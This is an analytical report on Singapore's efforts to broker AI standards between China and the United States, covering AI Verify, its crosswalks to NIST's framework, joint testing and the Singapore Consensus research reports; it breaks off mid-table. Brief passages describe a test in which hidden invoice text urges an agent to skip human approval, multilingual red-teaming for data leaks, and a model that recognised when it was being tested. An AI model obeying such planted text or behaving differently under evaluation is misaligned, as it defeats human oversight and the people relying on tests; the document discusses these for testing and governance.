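# Singapore as a broker of AI standards between China and the West

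## Singapore's position between China and the West

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people that trades heavily with both China and the United States. Since 2022 its government has tried to make different countries' AI guidelines easier to use together. Its main tool is AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit that companies use to check an AI system against 11 principles. Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have worked out how AI Verify corresponds to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the main US guidance on managing AI risk. Singapore has also twice brought Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and in November 2026 it finished a mapping exercise with a Chinese government institute.

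A broker is a third party that helps two sides deal with each other's rules. How much it can achieve depends on how closely the two sides want to link their standards, and on whether Washington and Beijing want anyone in between.

### What interoperability can mean

The interoperability of AI standards is the degree to which a company's work to meet one country's framework also counts, or at least makes sense, under another's. Suppose a company sells an invoice-paying AI agent in two countries that both require a person to approve an agent's high-stakes actions. (An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, such as by sending payments or deleting files.) Singapore's guidance comes close to this requirement. The government released a Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) has told parliament that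 organisations deploying AI should ensure meaningful human accountability, with controls that fit the system's risks and autonomy.

The most limited way to link the two frameworks is to give them a shared vocabulary. "High-stakes" could mean any payment above a certain sum in one country and any irreversible action in the other. "Approve" could mean a click on every payment or a manager's standing permission, given in the morning. Once the two governments agree on the terms, a company subject to both frameworks can build one approval screen and describe it in one way, but its staff still have to read both frameworks in full and demonstrate compliance twice.

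The next step is a crosswalk, a document that matches the items of one framework to those of another without changing either. The company looks up the approval item in the first framework, finds its counterpart in the second and reuses the same evidence: the written policy, the payment logs and the list of staff with authority to approve. If the second framework also requires, say, a record of the reasons for each approval, the company knows to add it. The saving is mostly in paperwork, and ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* similarly described the aim of the exercise with NIST as lowering the cost of meeting multiple requirements. A crosswalk does not oblige officials in either country to accept anything.

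In joint testing, bodies from different countries run the same evaluation on AI systems and compare methods and results. For the approval rule, testers might give the agent 500 invoices, some with hidden text urging it to skip approval, and count how often it pays without a human decision. If one team records one failure and the other records twenty on the same agent, they learn that their methods differ, which they could not have learnt by comparing documents. The company gains some confidence that a pass at home predicts a pass abroad. Singapore has done joint testing with Japan. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, included a joint testing report among the initiatives she announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

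Mutual recognition, in which one authority agrees to accept test results or certificates issued under another's rules, is the strongest link. A company tests its agent once, in Singapore, and uses the result to sell it abroad. No other link removes a whole round of testing. But a government that accepts foreign results gives up some control, because it has to deal with the consequences of a foreign laboratory's mistakes. Mutual recognition also needs a testing requirement that foreign results can satisfy. AI Verify and the NIST framework are both voluntary, so neither Singapore nor the United States has a compulsory test under them that it could waive.

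The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, does most of this work for Singapore. IMDA launched the AI Verify toolkit in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation followed in mid-2023 to support its development and use, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The Singapore AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University researches how to test AI models and works with similar institutes abroad.

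### Why Singapore is a candidate

Singapore's ministers have standing channels to both the United States and China. In July 2024 Teo and the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, chaired a technology dialogue in Singapore with the US secretary of state and national security advisor (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Second U.S.–Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue*, 2024). In a parliamentary answer of 9 September 2026, MDDI (2026) named a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. It also cited the digital programme that Singapore started within the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members. The programme gives Singapore a constituency of countries that will mostly use AI developed elsewhere.

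Singapore builds few frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, so it has no national champion whose methods it would want written into a standard. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, argued in September 2026 that the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value instead of trying to accumulate capacity. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reported that Tan compared this approach to Singapore's financial centre, which grew despite a small home market because firms and investors from all over the world could operate there with confidence. Incompatible AI rules threaten that model. Teo has said that Singapore attaches great importance to interoperability because divergent standards would be a challenge for its companies, according to Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織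 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of foreign press reports.

On 21 November 2026, at the end of a four-day visit to China, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he wants Singapore to remain a place where companies can test and deploy American, Chinese and other foreign technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). He gave self-driving cars as an example. The Chinese firms Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American firm Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

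Wong also conceded that some split may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. This is a large exception, since it probably includes the frontier models and advanced chips the two powers are fighting over. Staying open to both sides in those areas would be much harder than staying open to two makes of robotaxi.

### The pulls on its neutrality

Singapore is not equally close to the two powers. It is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (ITIF, 2026) lists seven original signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. Singapore was the only South-east Asian signatory at the launch, as the title of Ang's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025) indicates, but the Philippines has since joined.

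Membership in Pax Silica seems to commit Singapore to little. MDDI (2025) described the Pax Silica Declaration as non-binding. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked what Singapore contributed to the initiative, which companies took part and what the targets were. MDDI (2026) spoke of cooperation for mutual benefit but named no contribution, company or target.

The signature became more awkward once China had an organisation of its own. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body for AI cooperation and governance headquartered in the city. The founders included five of Singapore's partners in ASEAN, the association of South-east Asian states: Cambodia,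 Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar.

The American response came a month later. Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not stay in its AI coalition if they also joined the Chinese one, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, described a leaked State Department letter containing that warning for 35 partner nations.

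China has invited Singapore to join WAICO, and Singapore has neither accepted nor declined. In its answer of 9 September, MDDI confirmed the invitation, noted that ASEAN has no common position on either grouping, and said that Singapore would consider the offer alongside its wider dealings with China and other international AI initiatives. It added that one-to-one comparisons between initiatives are not very meaningful. That may be true of their contents, but a US ultimatum like the one Reuters reported would force Singapore to make that comparison. At the time, only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups.

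Analysts disagree about the value of WAICO membership for Singapore. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks it would give Singapore more say over AI governance standards if WAICO proves substantive and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thinks it could give Singapore access to technology it cannot develop at home and make it less dependent on the United States. Others quoted by Sun Media warn of American technology sanctions. Chong's point matters most for a broker of standards, because Singapore would have a reason to take part if WAICO did write standards.

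The United States has more immediate leverage over Singapore through chips. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to obtain a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. Large data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to sell computing power to companies based in China. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm headquartered in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

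Singapore chose to cooperate. Its government said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and Wong offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use their chips. In the same week, IMDA officials were in Beijing discussing AI policy and standards with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to its *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026).

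On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised this cooperation and told reporters, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." He said trust involves knowing where a chip sits and who can use it "from the other side of the world" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). Such a standard would exclude some customers, and under current US policy many of them would be Chinese. AI Verify, by contrast, is for checking how an AI system behaves, whoever made it. Singapore could work on both, but Beijing would have some reason to question whether a country that wrote the data-centre standard could manage AI Verify neutrally.

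### Whether the two powers need a broker

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI safety. On 20 September 2026, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and might meet again in two months. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

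Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, collected analysts' reactions to the alert system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that it requires only that both sides acknowledge their shared vulnerabilities, not that they have strategic trust. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought it was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but he doubted whether the two governments would use it well and noted that private companies had no part in it.

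Six days later Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". This wording was more tentative than the treaty proposal reported in headlines. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves the details for later, as in the UN's climate convention. Balakrishnan added that the world may need an international institution to set common technical standards for AI, and cited the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, noted that Singapore had also joined a declaration led by Finland and Norway that week. The declaration, signed by more than 20 countries and the European Union, called for binding international government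 oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation.

These positions go well beyond brokerage. Crosswalks are useful because frameworks differ, and a common technical standard would make them much less necessary. Singapore seems to treat its mappings as work it can do now, while the treaty and the institution remain ideas.

One reason to expect the great powers to deal with each other directly is that American and Chinese companies make the most powerful models, so their governments are best placed to learn of a serious failure and act on it. Passing a warning about a runaway agent through a third country would only delay it. If Sun is right that notification can work without trust, the usual reason for an intermediary also disappears. The two powers have also shown interest in settling matters among the largest states. When Wong spoke in November, the United States, China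 and Russia had just held a trilateral summit, and he cautioned against a "G3" world order.

Those who favour a broker can point to how poorly direct channels have worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The new dialogue also began amid tension. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their output, an accusation China called groundless. A channel between two governments on such terms can close at any time. It is also too narrow to help the company with the invoice-paying agent, because an alert system for national-security incidents would not show whether the company's approval step satisfies both frameworks. A third country could work that out without embarrassing either power, since a crosswalk leaves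 both frameworks unchanged.

On balance, the case for Singapore as a broker is strong for the weaker forms of interoperability and poor for mutual recognition. Singapore can draft shared terms and crosswalks with any technical agency willing to work with it. Some of this work could even help the alert system, because Sun's list of what that system needs includes protocols for classifying incidents, which are a kind of shared vocabulary. Wong suggested in October that interested countries start a pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026), and such a pilot could test these definitions. Singapore cannot bring about mutual recognition itself, since only American and Chinese authorities can decide to accept each other's certificates. The prospects for joint testing are less certain. It requires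 no treaty, but both sides would have to let outsiders probe their models, and each would want to be sure that what the testers learn in Singapore does not reach the other.

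## The crosswalks between AI Verify and the US framework

Singapore has two crosswalks with the United States, from October 2023 and May 2025, and they are the obvious model for any similar arrangement with China. The benefit to a company depends on how closely the matched items agree, and checking that requires reading the items.

### How the two frameworks are built

AI Verify is a long checklist that comes with testing software. The May 2025 edition of IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth (which includes societal and environmental well-being). Each principle has several outcomes, and each outcome has one or more processes, which are the steps a company takes to achieve it. For each process, IMDA names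 the evidence that would prove the company carried it out, usually an internal document. The company answers yes, no or not applicable, and explains where necessary.

Only five of the more than 100 checks are technical tests, in which software measures the AI system itself. For traditional AI (models that classify or predict), the tests determine which inputs drive a decision, whether error rates differ between groups of people, and how far accuracy falls when testers add noise to the data. For generative AI, the company runs benchmarks and does red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

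The company ends up with a report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), for a mock credit-risk model, sorts 85 process checks into met, unmet and not applicable. There is no pass mark. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* that AI Verify sets no ethical standards or thresholds of its own.

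The NIST AI RMF works at the level of the whole organisation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture; Map covers the context and possible effects of an AI system; Measure covers testing and tracking its risks; and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat and how. The functions are divided into 19 categories, whose subcategories describe desired outcomes. GOVERN 1.6, for example, calls for a way to keep an inventory of AI systems. NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may pick the ones that suit them. The framework includes no testing software.

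### The GOVERN 1 row of the 2023 crosswalk

When Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022, NIST was still running public workgroups on its own framework, and Singapore and NIST began to work together. They published the crosswalk on 13 October 2023 under the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They left out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST had no equivalent. The tests can still help a company with the US framework. For instance, AI Verify's fairness software calculates some of the metrics that NIST suggests for measuring bias.

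NIST (2023) is a three-page table with the 19 NIST categories in the left column and the reference numbers of AI Verify checks in the right. GOVERN 1 calls for policies, processes and practices for handling AI risk to be in place across the organisation, transparent and effectively implemented. Next to it are 17 entries under nine headings. Reproducibility (3.2.1, 3.11.1 and 3.14.1), security (5.4.1, 5.5 and 5.7) and fairness (7.2, 7.7 and 7.8) have three each. Safety (4.1.1 and 4.3.1) and robustness (6.1.1 and 6.5) have two each. The other four headings have one each: transparency (1.1.1), data governance (8.3.1), human agency and oversight (10.1.2), and organisational considerations (12.1).

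IMDA has since renumbered its checks, so anyone who looks up Transparency 1.1.1 in the current edition will find a different check. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024) gives the earlier wording. The company with the invoice-paying agent might want to use its AI Verify answers as evidence for GOVERN 1.

Transparency 1.1.1 asks the company to follow three guides from Singapore's data protection regulator. The evidence is an internal policy that requires staff to do so. This helps with GOVERN 1.1, under which an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal duties around AI, but only for privacy law and only in Singapore. (The 2025 edition adds the data protection laws of other countries.)

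Safety 4.1.1 calls for an "assessment of materiality", a judgement of how much harm the system could do, to be given to whoever is accountable for the system. The company would record how likely the agent is to pay a false invoice, how much money the company could lose and how much people supervise the agent, and would justify the controls it chose. This is good evidence for GOVERN 1.3, on matching the level of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. However, one assessment shows only that the company did this once, whereas NIST wants a process that covers all of the company's AI systems.

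Under Safety 4.3.1, someone who knows how the model is used should check it after deployment, with a log or register of the monitoring as evidence. GOVERN 1.5 instead covers monitoring of the risk management process. A company could review its model every week without checking whether that process works.

The table below extends this comparison to all seven subcategories of GOVERN 1. The crosswalk contains no judgements of coverage, so those in the table are based on the wording of the two frameworks.

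| NIST subcategory | Closest checks in the 2023 row | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Legal requirements | Transparency 1.1.1, Data Governance 8.3.1 | Partial: mostly data rules |
| 1.2 Trustworthy AI built into policies | Fairness 7.8 and checks under other headings | Partial: one system at a time |
| 1.3 Risk management in line with risk tolerance | Safety 4.1.1 | Partial: one system at a time |
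| 1.4 Transparent policies and controls | Safety 4.1.1 | Slight |
| 1.5 Monitoring and periodic review | Safety 4.3.1, Reproducibility 3.14.1 | Partial: the model, not the process |
| 1.6 Inventory of AI systems | Organisational Considerations 12.1 | None yet |
| 1.7 Decommissioning | Security 5.7 | Partial: security only |

The entry for the inventory is blank because check 12.1 was unfinished; the *Annex* still marked it as "in development" three months after the crosswalk came out. The row also omits Accountability 9.1, on clear internal roles for the use of AI, although defined roles are part of GOVERN 1.5. The crosswalk lists that check one row down, under GOVERN 2.

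So the company's AI Verify answers would be useful evidence for GOVERN 1 but would not satisfy it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes the crosswalk more generously, as a way for companies to use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks.

### What the 2025 crosswalk added

The second crosswalk covers NIST's Generative AI Profile, which lists suggested actions for generative AI under the subcategories of the main framework. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches 212 of these actions to between one and four AI Verify checks each. This is much more detailed than the first crosswalk, which has 19 rows of categories.

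For example, IMDA matches GV-1.7-001, the first action under GOVERN 1.7 (the subcategory on decommissioning), to Accountability 9.4.1, which calls for a manual on deactivating an AI model and a plan for telling the people affected. The company with the invoice agent would set out how to switch the agent off, what happens to the data it holds, and how staff who depend on it will pay suppliers. This meets the aim of GOVERN 1.7 far better than the 2023 match, which covered only end-of-life security. IMDA matches the next action, GV-1.7-002, to the same check and to a security check on the disposal of data and models.

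AI Verify fits the US framework better than before largely because Singapore rewrote it. Singapore released the new edition on 29 May 2025, one day after the date on the crosswalk. Parts of the new edition come almost word for word from NIST. Outcome 4.10, on scientific integrity in testing, repeats MAP 2.3, and outcome 9.11, on weighing AI against alternatives without AI, repeats MANAGE 2.1. Neither outcome was in the edition that the 2023 crosswalk used. If Beijing wanted an equally close fit, Singapore might have to borrow Chinese wording too.

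Finer matching still leaves some ambiguity. IMDA matches 19 different NIST actions to a single check, Accountability 9.10.1, on gathering feedback from people outside the development team. The check includes many tasks, from tests of the user instructions to metrics for the feedback. A company that answers "yes" has not shown which of the 19 actions it has taken, so an American customer who cares about one of them would have to ask for the underlying documents.

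### What a match means

NIST has published guidance on this problem, though for cybersecurity and privacy documents. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) defines a crosswalk as a mapping that records only that two items are related. A crosswalk saves readers a little time by pointing them to the relevant passages, but they still have to read both documents to understand how the items relate.

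The guidance offers a more informative style, borrowed from set theory, with five possible relations between item A and item B:

- A equals B.
- A is a subset of B: B contains everything in A and more.
- A is a superset of B: A contains everything in B and more.
- A intersects with B: they overlap, but each has something the other lacks.
- A and B have no relationship.

The mapper also states whether the comparison concerns the wording, the meaning or the practical result. For example, two NIST frameworks contain the same sentence about issuing and checking credentials, except that one uses "users" and the other "individuals". The sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

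For a company, how two matched requirements relate matters more than the fact that they match. It has nothing left to do if the foreign requirement is a subset of one it already meets at home, but if the two only intersect, it has some work left and needs to know what. Neither of Singapore's crosswalks with the US framework labels its matches as subsets or intersections. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) does this in comparing the NIST AI RMF with a private catalogue of controls. It marks GOVERN 1 as a subset of one control and as intersecting with another.

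Unlabelled matches are especially risky in a chain. Suppose three countries have rules on payment agents. Country A requires a log of payments. Country B requires a log of payments and a list of staff who may approve them. Country C requires only the list of staff. As sets of requirements:

- A = {log}
- B = {log, list}
- C = {list}

Crosswalks can correctly match A to B and B to C even when A and C have nothing in common. In that case, a company that meets A's rule has done nothing towards meeting C's. The chain is safe if each item is equal to the next or a subset of it, since A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C imply A ⊆ C. A plain list of matches does not show whether this condition holds. In a related warning, Scarfone and colleagues say that users should not assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

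This affects Singapore's hopes of acting as a broker. AI Verify has crosswalks with the US framework, but adding one with a Chinese framework would not by itself produce a US–China crosswalk. Someone would still have to compare the American and Chinese texts directly, at least where the matches were only partial.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible hub

An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the middle document instead. Published in 2023, it sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI, covering policies, roles, resources, impact assessments and suppliers. Ten national frameworks would need 45 crosswalks to link every pair, but only ten if each linked to one common standard. A common standard also has some political appeal, since neither the US nor China would have to treat the other's document as the reference point.

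Both AI Verify and the NIST framework have crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can try to map one to the other through the ISO standard. Microsoft wrote the NIST framework's crosswalk, which NIST hosts. It matches GOVERN 1.7, on decommissioning, to a single ISO item, 6.2.6, which covers operation and monitoring. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) then groups 6.2.6 with six other ISO controls and matches the whole group to 31 AI Verify items. One of these, Security 5.7, is relevant because it covers the end of a system's life. Another, Fairness 7.7, is about flagging bias and has nothing to do with decommissioning. A company using the two crosswalks this way would have to sort through all 31 items itself.

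The ISO crosswalk is also out of date. It uses AI Verify's old numbering, including a twelfth heading that does not exist in the 2025 edition. The US crosswalk will need similar updates because NIST is revising its framework. A hub saves work only if someone keeps every crosswalk to it current, and a match made through the hub can be no more precise than the looser of the two matches it combines.

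The three documents also serve different purposes. West, Hubbard and Friedman compared them for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and concluded that they complement each other, with guidance that ranges from risk management to system testing and formal certification. These differences are a reason to use the documents together, but also to expect that many matches between them will be partial.

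### Listing and use

NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks to its AI framework. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a listed crosswalk must map the framework to a resource that is free to use online, must reflect the framework accurately and must not advertise a product or service. NIST staff review each submission. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

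These conditions would not exclude a crosswalk to a Chinese document. They mention neither nationality nor language, and anyone may submit a crosswalk. The rule on free access could exclude a standard behind a paywall, but NIST does not seem to apply it strictly, since its list has five crosswalks to ISO documents, which ISO normally sells. The list includes documents from Singapore, Japan and South Korea but none from China. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the November rule on chip exports, so a Chinese entry could still meet political resistance.

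A crosswalk does not create mutual recognition or a common test, even when NIST lists it. It also does not lead to a certificate, because AI Verify has no pass mark.

There is little public evidence that companies use the crosswalks. The AI Verify Foundation invites companies to try AI Verify as a way of meeting both frameworks and to share their experience, but its *Resource Library* presents none that has done so. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the crosswalk's practical relevance to companies active in both countries "cannot be overstated", but it did not name one. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the companies consulted on AI Verify, which shows interest in the framework but is little evidence of interest in the crosswalks. Some companies may use the crosswalks privately, as a reference for compliance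 staff. But because both frameworks are voluntary, few companies are likely to face enough duplicate work to need a crosswalk.

### What joint testing can find

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether AI agents could carry out routine work without leaking sensitive data. They set 12 realistic multi-step tasks in areas such as customer service and office productivity. The main result, according to the summary on Singapore AISI's page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), was that an agent can complete a task and still mishandle data along the way. The institutes concluded that testing whether an agent completes a task correctly is not enough to judge whether it is safe.

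The 2025 crosswalk matches three NIST actions to Data Governance 8.3.2, a check on whether a system's output contains personal data. A company could satisfy that check by scanning a chatbot's answers and still miss an agent that emails a customer's file to the wrong person. The leak risk would still count as covered under both frameworks. The joint test exposes this gap because testers have to decide what counts as a leak and then watch what the agent does.

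Testing across countries can also reveal weaknesses that a developer testing only in English could overlook. In its 2026 Red Teaming Challenge, Singapore gathered participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to probe generative AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. According to Singapore AISI, they found that security behaviour was inconsistent and protection inadequate across languages.

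Governments run joint tests mainly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members have tested agents as well as models in several languages. The network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Singapore, Japan and South Korea but not China. Unless it admits a Chinese institute, Singapore would need a separate agreement to test models with one. That agreement would need to cover which models to test, who sees the results and what each side may publish.

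## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

Singapore's other effort, the Singapore Consensus, is a pair of reports in which researchers from China, the West and elsewhere set out the problems in technical AI safety that most need work. It starts at an earlier stage than a crosswalk, which needs two finished frameworks to compare. For many risks of advanced AI, there is little to compare because researchers do not yet know what a good test or safeguard looks like. The 2026 edition adds a Companion Report on AI agents, which compares guidance from several governments and so is much closer to standards.

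### How the researchers reached a consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft. An eight-member planning committee, which included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared it. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science that Bengio chairs, and on research agendas from NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025).

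The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, worked in much the same way. A steering committee of 14 and the other participants commented on an updated draft. The final report, dated July, is on the Singapore AISI website and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

"Consensus" here means the writers' judgement of where the contributors broadly agree. Neither report mentions a vote or carries signatures. Both have a notice that contributors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, so a contributor from Huawei or Anthropic doesn't commit the company to anything.

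According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers wanted research areas that were both "broadly agreed to be valuable" and prioritised. The 2026 contributors share a list of worthwhile problems but concede that they do not all agree on how to prioritise them.

### Who took part

The table shows the main affiliations in the two lists of contributors.

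| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities and research institutes | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese ministry think tanks | None | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
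| Western AI companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| European government bodies | UK AI Security Institute, EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute, EU AI Office |
| US federal bodies | None | None |

The biggest change is in the Chinese contributors, who were mostly academics in 2025. By 2026 they included staff of large technology companies and of CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

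Chinese organisations also gained more influence over the text. They had two of the eight seats on the 2025 planning committee and five of the 14 on the 2026 steering committee, counting Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. Oskar Galeev, one of the three lead writers in 2026, also came from Concordia AI.

The US government was absent in both years. The only contributor from an American public body, in 2025, worked for New York City's technology office. The closest link to NIST in 2026 was Elham Tabassi, who led the development of its AI framework before moving to the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

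The two lists also include no one from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards that writes much of China's AI safety guidance. So neither of the bodies whose documents a US–China crosswalk would compare had a listed representative. By contrast, staff from Singapore's own agency, IMDA, helped to steer the 2026 report, coordinate the writing and run the secretariat.

### What they agreed to study

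The 2025 report divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe a harm is. In an "uplift study", for instance, researchers compare how well people carry out a task such as a cyberattack with and without an AI model. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result. Control covers how people or other software monitor the system after deployment and intervene if it misbehaves.

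In 2026 the contributors added societal resilience, which had been a small part of the control section. It covers preparation for failures that prevention doesn't stop. Measures include faster software patching, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and shared reporting of incidents. The contributors argued that the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. This is especially clear with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove their safeguards. The contributors estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by only three to 12 months.

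The 2026 edition also gives more attention to models that recognise when they are being tested. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often said it was being tested, and concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). This also affects joint testing, because two institutes may get the same reassuring result only because the model recognised both tests.

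### Areas of mutual interest

Both reports argue that rivals have reason to share some of this work in "areas of mutual interest", where a developer or country gives up little by cooperating and everyone benefits. They cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. No company or country gains from an AI accident, and a few prominent accidents, wherever they happen, could turn the public against AI worldwide.

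The comparison works best for lessons from accidents, because learning why a competitor's part failed does little to help a manufacturer build a faster aircraft. Safety and performance are harder to separate in AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a safety technique that also makes models more useful. Boeing and Airbus are also based in allied countries, while the United States and China each worry about what the other's military could do with better AI.

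The reports cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that some areas suit cooperation. Bengio and Mindermann worked on both that paper and the Consensus, so it is not independent support. But the paper is more cautious than the reports. It considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. On these criteria, verification methods and written protocols look easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. The Consensus lists "risk evaluations" among its promising areas without mentioning that ranking.

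If American and Chinese researchers agreed that no company should release a model that lets a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, writing down that risk threshold would reveal almost nothing about anyone's technology. Bucknall and colleagues classify risk thresholds as protocols, which mostly codify what both sides already know. A threshold may still have a commercial cost, because a company whose model is just above it would have to delay a release. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

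Someone then has to check whether a model crosses the threshold. A realistic test might require detailed knowledge of the networks an attacker would target, which neither government wants to hand over. The results would also show how well the model can attack, and perhaps which safeguards failed. For biological weapons, even the test questions could be sensitive. So mutual interest is a strong argument for agreeing on a threshold but a much weaker one for testing models against it together.

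Rivals could narrow this gap by sharing general testing software while keeping the dangerous questions and the results to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues think tools such as Inspect, from the UK, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, probably expose no sensitive information. The 2026 contributors also propose "double-blind" testing, in which the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see the exact tests. They say secure testing of this kind is possible, but that practice lags behind.

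### The Companion Report on agents

The Companion Report moves from research to what companies should do now. One of its stated aims is to map governance frameworks and find areas of alignment that could support interoperability and mutual recognition. Its ten principles for AI agents follow the stages of a system's life:

- **Design:** least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), traceable identity (people can tell which agent acted and for whom) and auditability (they can reconstruct what it did).
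- **Testing and release:** validated deployment (release criteria suited to the agent's autonomy), adversarial resilience (defences against attacks such as hidden instructions) and multi-agent stability (preventing failures that arise when agents interact).
- **Operation:** runtime assurance (checking that the agent has not drifted from its tested behaviour), interruptibility (people can pause, stop or reverse it), legibility (they can understand its decisions) and human oversight (they decide at defined points).

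For each principle, the paper summarises official guidance and then describes what companies do. It calls least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. The table lists four of the bodies it cites, with an illustration based on the company that has the invoice-paying agent.

| | IMDA | NIST | China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
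|---|---|---|---|---|
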